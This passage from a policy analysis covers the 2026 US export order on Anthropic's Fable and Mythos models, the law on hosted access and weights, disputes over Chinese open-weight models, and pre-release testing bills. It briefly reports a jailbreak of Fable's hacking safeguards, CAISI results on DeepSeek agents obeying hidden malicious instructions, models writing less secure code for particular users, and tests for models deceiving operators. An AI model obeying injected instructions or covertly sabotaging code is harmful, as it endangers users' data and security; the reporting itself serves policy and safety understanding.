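On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it made either model available to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

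Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limited Fable's help with hacking. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials about the jailbreak. It reportedly gave users the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) attributes the concerns to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency.

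Restricting access by nationality did not suit this problem, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak and most foreign customers had no interest in it. The order blocked the jailbreak completely only because Anthropic could not identify its customers by nationality and shut them all out. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers protested that the shutdown was hampering legitimate defensive work.

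On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. This suggests that officials put more trust in knowing who the users were than in the filters. The same day, a second developer said it was limiting the first release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

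Commerce withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June but reserved the right to reinstate it. According to Baran, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The commitment on future models may matter more than the 18-day restriction, because it gives the government a role in Anthropic's release decisions that Congress never created.

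### How a letter can require a licence

Under the Export Administration Regulations, BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items and the destinations that require a licence. It can act faster by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which notifies the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Nothing about the Anthropic order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the public could read the first letter only after Bloomberg obtained it.

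The letter cited two legal provisions:

- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

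Commerce relied on the concept of a deemed export to cover people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled weights to a colleague from India who is not a permanent US resident, the company is deemed to have exported them to India.

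Section 734.7 exempts published software and technology from the regulations. The main test is whether the public can obtain the item without restrictions on passing it on, and a model that anyone may download and share would normally meet that test. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption for Fable. An open-weight developer would have a much stronger claim, because Fable's customers never received a copy they could pass on.

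Commerce could narrow the exemption without Congress because the exemption is part of a regulation. It did this in 2020 for computer files used to 3D-print guns, so those files can remain under export control even after someone posts them online. It could try a similar exception for weights, but developers would challenge it as a restriction on speech.

Section 4819 of the Export Control Reform Act already makes wilful violations of the controls punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties, which do not require proof of wilfulness, can reach $300,000 per violation (a figure that BIS adjusts for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

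An Anthropic executive who knew of the June letter and kept serving foreign customers without a licence could have faced prosecution, whereas a developer who posts weights under the exemption commits no offence. The Center for AI Policy's model law has a higher maximum sentence of 25 years. More importantly, it would punish developers for breaking the conditions of a permit even if nothing left the country.

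### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Many lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to issue the June order. The regulations work best when one party transfers an identifiable item to another, but with a hosted model it is hard to say what the item is. Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* lists three candidates: the weights, the act of running the model, and the capability itself.

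A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on the BIS website when the agency sent the letter.

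Commerce's most likely defence is that a foreign laboratory could gain some of Fable's abilities without obtaining the weights, by training its own model on a huge number of Fable's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of this practice, called distillation. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation is also a better reason for limiting bulk queries, or barring particular laboratories, than for cutting off a Canadian employee of an American firm.

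Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, raised the further possibility that a single answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. An essay in Just Security argues that frontier models can probably already generate such information, whatever restrictions apply to their weights. This theory avoids the difficulty over "release", because the user clearly receives the answer. But the June letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models and did not identify any dangerous answers or controlled items.

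The order's worldwide scope was also hard to justify. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using a provision about specific countries to restrict every foreign person. The firm does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Sanctions law would not have solved the problem. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so sanctions could apply to a hosted model more naturally than export law. However, the statute behind them forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include Fable and its answers. Export law has no such exemption, but it may not cover services.

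Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on whether access counts as an export. The company might well have lost, because courts usually defer to the government on national security and Congress has exempted export decisions from much of ordinary administrative law. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

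Commerce would have a stronger case if it restricted the weights of a closed model, because whoever receives the weights has the working model. Rozenshtein regards them as "the actual technology item itself". Once weights are public, they fall under the exemption in section 734.7, so Commerce's authority over them is clearest while they are private.

### Whether weights are speech

If Commerce tried to remove that exemption for weights, it would revive a 1990s dispute over export restrictions on encryption software. According to an essay in Lawfare, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption method called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that both were speech, which made the licence requirement an unconstitutional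 prior restraint.

The law on publishing code is less settled than defenders of open weights often suggest. *The Open Weight Paradox* overstates the case when it claims that courts have consistently protected code and that limits on its publication face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. An appeals panel agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its encryption rules. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The judges applied a more lenient test because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

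The Bernstein court also relied on people's ability to read source code, and people cannot read weights. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, legal scholars who disagreed about the merits of SB 1047 agreed that the free-speech objection to it was "quite weak".

One argument for treating a language model's weights as speech is that they produce language, and another is that researchers publish them to share their work. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thinks the connection with language should count for a lot. In a comment that thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he also urges lawyers to find better arguments than the slogan that code is speech. According to an essay in Lawfare, courts could strike down AI rules if lawmakers do not pay close attention to which part of a system they regulate. A law that restricts weights because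 they help people build weapons should be easier to defend than one that restricts them because of the opinions a model expresses.

Licensing before publication is the hardest form of restriction to defend, even if weights have only partial protection. If a law punishes harmful publications afterwards, a court can judge what happened. A licensing official must rely on a prediction to stop a publication, and can delay it for months by not replying. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. In 1979, a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

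Because a release is permanent, anyone who wants to restrict open weights needs the government to act before publication, when the Constitution gives it the least freedom to do so.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must quickly grant the licence or go to court, the court must rule promptly, and the government must prove that it may suppress the material. By contrast, a company that receives an "is informed" letter must comply first, and has to sue if it wants to challenge the letter.

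Protections like these would make it harder for the government to refuse a licence. Officials would have to convince a judge that a particular model was dangerous, and the available evidence is often ambiguous. The inconclusive laboratory trial of 2025 would not have been enough to do so. A government that wants licensing to survive in court therefore has a strong reason to pay for larger trials.

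### Reactions from allies, companies and Congress

The June order probably did more to promote open weights than to limit them. President Macron gave his warning about an American off switch at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Japan's Sakana advertised a new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". An essay in Lawfare reports both statements and argues that the loss of trust will be difficult to repair. Both companies had a commercial interest in making these claims, and their statements do not show how many customers changed suppliers.

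CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* places the episode in a longer history of officials trying to avoid controlling exports too little, which lets adversaries gain military capabilities, or too much, which can have "equally dire" consequences. Cremean (2026) describes a similar balance between security and technological advantage in AI export policy. The June 2026 order illustrates the danger of controlling too much, because it gave foreign customers a reason to avoid the American products that Washington wanted them to adopt.

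Congress did not clarify the law. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology, including through cloud services. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, which suggests the agency did not think it already had that power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bill had some support in both parties but had not become law by mid-November.

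### The November rule and the remaining chokepoints

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went ahead without the bill and, on 15 November 2026, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, which took effect four days later. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States therefore no longer has a standing export control designed for weights, although Commerce can still send letters to individual companies.

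The new rule restricts computing power instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on BIS's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips at about 15,800 points each.

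This approach is consistent with Khawam's argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Following a model from training to use is a good way to test this argument.

Export controls can do the most during training, because a developer needs many chips in one place for months. Even there, the November threshold leaves considerable room. At the speed assumed for breakout time, 760 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months:

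(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (760 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.1 × 10^7 seconds

Training a model with 10^26 operations on the same chips would take more than ten years, so the rule hinders the largest projects much more than efficient ones. A developer might also rent from several data centres, each below the threshold, although BIS counts centres together if they share workloads.

A licence requirement will not stop a spy from stealing trained weights held in private storage, but licence conditions can make the owner guard them better. The Diffusion Rule attempted this, and nothing in export law has replaced that part of it. Controls on hosted access could also slow distillation, which can transfer a closed model's abilities to an open one. The Anthropic order showed that a letter can end access within a day, but it also cut off every legitimate customer.

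To control publication itself, the government would have to license each recipient or forbid release. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, "destroying the core of open access", and would do little to reduce misuse inside the United States.

Running a model whose weights are public still requires chips, but far fewer than developing it did. DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes of weights would fit on nine H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, about 1% of the November threshold. Chip controls at this level cannot prevent a foreign group from using a published model. On this evidence, Khawam is largely right that the useful points of control come before publication and that the strongest is the supply of chips for training.

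Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. Congress could impose that duty on American developers without using export law. The duty would be much harder to enforce against developers in China, and by the summer of 2026 some administration officials were suggesting restrictions on Chinese open models themselves.

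## The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a cheap model that performed close to OpenAI's best. Nine days later, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Eighteen months after that, a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, led the Trump administration to consider bans of its own. Even if American law forbade Americans to use Chinese models, Chinese companies could still publish them.

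### Hawley's import ban

The text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), does not mention downloads or model weights. It could still make downloading R1 a crime, through three provisions:

- From 180 days after enactment, nobody may import AI technology or intellectual property that China developed or produced.
- "Technology" includes software for running AI, as well as chips, servers and cloud services. A file of weights would very probably count.
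- Anyone who wilfully breaks the ban faces the criminal penalties of the Export Control Reform Act, which go up to a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

The bill does not define "importation", so it is unclear whether downloading a model counts. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that a trade agency's power over imported "articles" did not extend to digital files sent over the internet. Hawley chose the broader word "technology", so a prosecutor could argue that a person who downloads R1 from a server in China imports it. That argument would be harder to make for a copy on a server in California, because the file was already in the country. A prosecutor would normally also have to show that the user knew the download was illegal, which is what "wilfully" usually means in criminal law.

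TechInformed (2025) reported that people who downloaded R1 could face 20 years in prison and that companies could be fined $100 million. The $100 million fine comes from a different part of the bill, which bans joint AI research with Chinese institutions and carries no prison term. In theory, a student could therefore go to prison for downloading R1 but only be fined for helping a Chinese university develop its successor.

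The bill would also ban exports of AI technology to China, and it has no exemption for published technology. An American company that posts weights for anyone to download makes them available in China too, so the bill might have restricted American open models as well as Chinese ones.

Senator Hawley's office called DeepSeek a "data-harvesting" model in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. This is a fair complaint about DeepSeek's own app, which stores users' conversations in China, but a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines sends DeepSeek no data. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, objected that Hawley's bill risked stifling American innovation and damaging the technical lead he wanted to protect.

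The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. On 30 August 2026, PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* still listed the bill as "Introduced". The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Kimi K3 and the open letter

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which by Moonshot's account made it the largest open-weight model yet. AKE's *China* (2026), a briefing from a risk consultancy, reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard for website programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep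 Its AI Open* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that an official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Because of the June export order, Anthropic had offered Fable to the public for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, so answers from Fable could have contributed only to the last stages of K3's training.

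The Commerce Department had already drafted rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them, according to an Axios report summarised in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. K3 and White House staff changes revived the idea. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites New York Times reporting that the White House now preferred bans on specific models to a ban on all Chinese ones, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions.

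On 24 July, companies that benefit from open models responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and many smaller firms signed it, but Anthropic did not. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that governments should not respond by prohibiting open weights. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared training data and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that unlawful copying of closed models needs a legal remedy.

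OpenAI's signature on the letter looks inconsistent with the lobbying the New York Times described, though the two are compatible on a narrow reading, since the letter defends open weights in general and never mentions China. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment.

Both sides had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while cheaper Chinese models put pressure on their prices. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and DoorDash, another signatory, uses Kimi for some internal tasks. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power. These financial interests are a good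 reason to distrust the companies' motives, but they do not determine whether the companies' arguments are right.

### What the administration has decided since July

The White House held back from a ban. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to the New York Times. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports that they turned to making American models more competitive after protests from Silicon Valley. Industry officials expected no hard measures before President Xi Jinping's visit in September.

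By mid-November officials were considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI Use*, which carries a Reuters report of 18 November, gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials wanted to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear how much support the idea had. Reuters added that the government had so far not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

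Pressure to act was already growing. Huang, who had led the industry's resistance to a ban, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the Reuters report. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that he had come under scrutiny for his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Later that month, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report on American companies' reliance on Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises the report and highlights its recommendation that the United States build up its own open-weight models.

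### The case for bans

People who want bans worry that American companies could come to depend on models from a rival state, and that anyone in the world could use a dangerous model once a Chinese company has published it.

There is good evidence that American companies already use Chinese models heavily. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, found that 60% of American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Its customers shop around between models, so they may not be typical, but the figure also leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. The House committees found that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers buy access online.

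*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, describes how this dependence could deepen. Low prices and published weights attract users, who improve the models and build on them, and the improvements attract more users. By March 2026, developers had posted more than 100,000 Qwen-derived models on Hugging Face. If American companies stopped investing in open models because they could not match Chinese prices, switching back later would be slow and expensive.

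A dependent company might also be running a model with a hidden flaw. A developer could train a model to write sound code for most people but slightly insecure code for a particular customer, and a test that didn't imitate that customer would miss the flaw. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is, which could cause harm even if nobody planned it.

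The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, found in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in material they were processing. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The result on hidden instructions is more relevant to an honest business, because an outsider could use them to steal its data. The jailbreak result matters less than it seems for a downloaded model, since a criminal can remove the refusals anyway.

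Uren found the House report vague about these risks. The report warns that ordinary security tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but such tests might miss problems in any AI model. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the files before it uses them. These precautions reduce the risk from a hidden flaw without a ban, though a small company may not take them.

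Catastrophic misuse is harder to prevent with precautions, because the attacker chooses how to run the model. If a Chinese company published a model that could take over corporate networks or help a novice with a pathogen, American rules on testing and release would have achieved very little. How soon that might happen depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### How far open models lag

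In July 2026 the UK's AISI estimated the lag, which NTIA had called the policymaking runway, at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put it at about four months overall. CAISI's 2025 comparison also found that DeepSeek's models trailed the leading American ones, most of all in software engineering and cyber tasks.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites leading Chinese AI founders who are more pessimistic and think a shortage of computing power leaves their country roughly two years behind. Both figures can be right if Chinese companies make up for scarce chips with efficient designs and distillation. In that case, the gap on benchmarks could widen if American companies found a way to prevent distillation.

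The shorter estimates can be checked against AISI's simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview first completed the 32-step attack in April 2026. If open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, one of them should have become able to do the same between August and November. Kimi K3 came out in July, before that period, and The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks at the time. That fits AISI's estimate, but it would also fit a longer lag. A fair test would give the best open models of late 2026 the same network and the same number of attempts.

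A short lag between closed and open-weight models is a reason to build defences quickly. Once a closed model shows a dangerous ability, software companies and hospitals would have perhaps half a year to prepare before anyone could download a similar model. A ban on American use of Chinese models would not give them more time, because it would not bind the developers or most of the possible attackers.

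### Alternatives to a ban

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said he does not want a ban on open weights. He favours controls on chips and a risk assessment of every frontier model before release. Chip controls have the advantage of taking effect before there are any weights to copy. The risk assessment would be based on a model's dangers, regardless of where it was developed or whether the developer publishes the weights.

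Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese models with the most training compute used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, and that no released Chinese model was estimated to have passed 10^26 by 20 October. But K3 still came close to the best American models. Moonshot has no obligation to submit its models to an American assessment unless its access to American customers depends on it. An assessment should account for the removal of safeguards, but this would make it much harder for an open model to pass. Amodei's proposal could therefore keep the most capable open models off the American market without banning them. Anthropic would benefit from that because it sells only closed models.

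The leading American developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, proposes that any company using the exemption should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. American releases are now occasional and voluntary, which makes it hard for other companies to plan around them. If releases were dependable, competing hosts would push the price of using the models towards the cost of computing, as they already do for Qwen and DeepSeek.

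The institute admits that the models would have to meet three demanding conditions: they must be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. A model slightly better than the best Chinese one would be the most likely to qualify, because publishing it would add little risk. An evaluator who failed a model just before its scheduled release would face pressure to reconsider. The proposal also does not address the risk of a dangerous Chinese release.

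Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the 2024 model law, and the institute defends openness more generally. The best recent evidence for its side is that the June export order did not affect companies with downloaded models, and that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate the July attack. The open letter similarly argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers and that a few closed providers are "single points of failure".

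The letter relies heavily on a comparison with open-source software. Seger and colleagues disputed that comparison in 2023 because flaws in models are harder to fix. The signatories also do not say what they would do about a model that was clearly too dangerous to publish. The case for openness is convincing for K3 and its predecessors, but justifying the publication of an open equivalent of Mythos 5 would require much better evidence about defence.

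### Whether a ban could work

That same summer, the White House banned Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots, according to The Week's *AI*. Customs officers can stop a robot at a port, but a model is a set of files that anyone can copy. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that an outright ban could be nearly impossible to enforce once a model is public. The government could order Hugging Face to delete K3, but users could still get it from a Chinese website, a file-sharing network or someone who had already downloaded it.

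A ban on specific models would also have to cover models built on them. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A law banning K2.5 would have to specify whether Composer 2 was legal and how much additional training makes a Chinese model American. Someone could rename a model's files and fine-tune it lightly to hide its origin.

American hosts are much easier to regulate than individual users, and large models depend on them. At one byte per weight, K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each:

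2,800 ÷ 80 = 35

Even when compressed to half a byte per weight, as is common, K3 would need 18 chips. Few companies own that many, but renting 35 costs about $88 an hour at the rate assumed earlier of $2.50 per chip. Most American users therefore rent the machines or buy access from a company that runs the model for them. If the government forbade American cloud companies to offer K3, most large businesses would probably stop using it. The smaller versions of Qwen, which fit on a laptop, would be almost unaffected.

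An order that made hosts liable could have much the same effect as a ban. In 2025 officials considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. No careful company would guarantee the security of any large model. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, expected the government to create just enough legal risk to make regulated businesses avoid Chinese models. He warned that scaring off the big cloud companies as well would "just drive startups to sketchier providers". If those providers were abroad, American data would leave the country, which is what Hawley had objected to. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies argued in a letter to the administration that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading.

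| Measure | Effect on an American company | Effect on a determined attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on importing or downloading | Must stop using Chinese models | Very small, because copies remain available |
| Ban on specific models | Must switch to another model | Very small, for the same reason |
| Ban or liability for American hosts | Must run the model itself or go abroad | Some inconvenience with the largest models |
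| Limits on federal purchasing | May have to choose between the model and federal contracts | None |
| Public disclosure | Possible embarrassment | None |

A ban on hosts is therefore a reasonable way to reduce dependence, if the government is willing to make American companies pay more for AI. It would work poorly against weapons uplift or loss of control, because it would mainly constrain people who obey the law. A rule that only slowed the largest models might still help in an emergency, for example by giving software companies a little time to repair flaws that a new model had exposed.

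### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government has its own reasons to promote open models. Cheung and Wang explain that publishing them helps make up for the shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. On 17 July, the day after K3's release, President Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who saw the American plans as a sign of fear about losing a technological monopoly and predicted that the plans would not halt China's progress.

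Xi also warned about AI's rapid advance in the same speech, and officials were already discussing limits. The Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, warns that defects in an open-source foundation model can spread to models built on it. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China.

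On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights and core private technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

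Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on what Chinese law calls "important data". K3 and three other Chinese models meet the second test, but the ministry said the controls would not apply to technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The third test could apply to a fairly weak model, because it does not name a ranking body and a model could qualify by being popular.

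The ministry gave safety as its reason, citing AI that writes malicious code by itself and the danger of such technology reaching terrorists or other non-state groups. It also promised automatic licences for open-source development, so companies could go ahead with those exports once they had registered them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. If the ministry keeps that promise, the rules will barely slow publication. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers the consequences for countries that hoped to gain AI sovereignty from these models.

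The draft might push Chinese companies towards closed models even if officials never refuse a licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through an online interface, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models. A company that kept its weights in China and sold online access would avoid the licensing paperwork and earn more money. Some Chinese developers had begun to keep their newest weights private by April, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

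The public consultation ended on 15 November. If Beijing starts refusing licences, American companies could keep using K3 but might never get its successor. That possibility strengthens the case for open models from American developers and makes an American ban on Chinese ones less necessary.

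## Bills in Congress to require approval before release

On 29 September 2025, eight months after proposing a ban on Chinese AI, Senator Hawley introduced a bill on domestic models with Senator Blumenthal, his co-author on the 2023 letter to Meta. It would require developers to take part in federal testing before releasing their most powerful models. Five more proposals followed in 2026. None had become law by early December, and they differ on whether the government could stop a developer from publishing weights.

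### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 53. The bill has no revenue test, so a university that trained such a model would have the same duties as Google. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it.

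The bill's definition of "deploy" includes publishing weights. It covers giving outsiders access to a system, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Before deploying, a developer must join the Energy Department's testing programme and provide whatever the Secretary requests to run the programme, which may include code, training data and weights. Anyone who doesn't comply must pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum.

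These duties also apply to anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. The bill does not define the phrase or set a minimum amount of computing for such modifications. A start-up that fine-tuned a published frontier model and posted the result might therefore owe the department the same cooperation as the original developer. Early versions of SB 1047 had the same gap.

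The Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, would have 90 days to set up the programme. The programme would run classified tests for loss of control, use by foreign enemies or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and attempts by a model to deceive its operators. Testers would have to use jailbreaks at least as strong as those they expect in the real world. The bill doesn't mention fine-tuning, which is a greater threat than jailbreaks to an open model's safeguards, but testers could demand the weights and try it.

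Each developer would receive a report on the risks found. Within 360 days the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including any recommendations for licensing and for monitoring AI hardware. The programme would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which chatbots often do in harmless ways. Testers would find this behavior in almost every model, so they would have to grade its severity before the finding could inform a decision about a release.

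### Whether the tests amount to a veto

The bill contains no explicit federal veto over new models, although Dean Ball objected that it would create one. It sets no minimum test score, and the Secretary cannot refuse a release because the results are alarming. A developer that had cooperated fully could legally publish the weights of a model that had done badly on every test.

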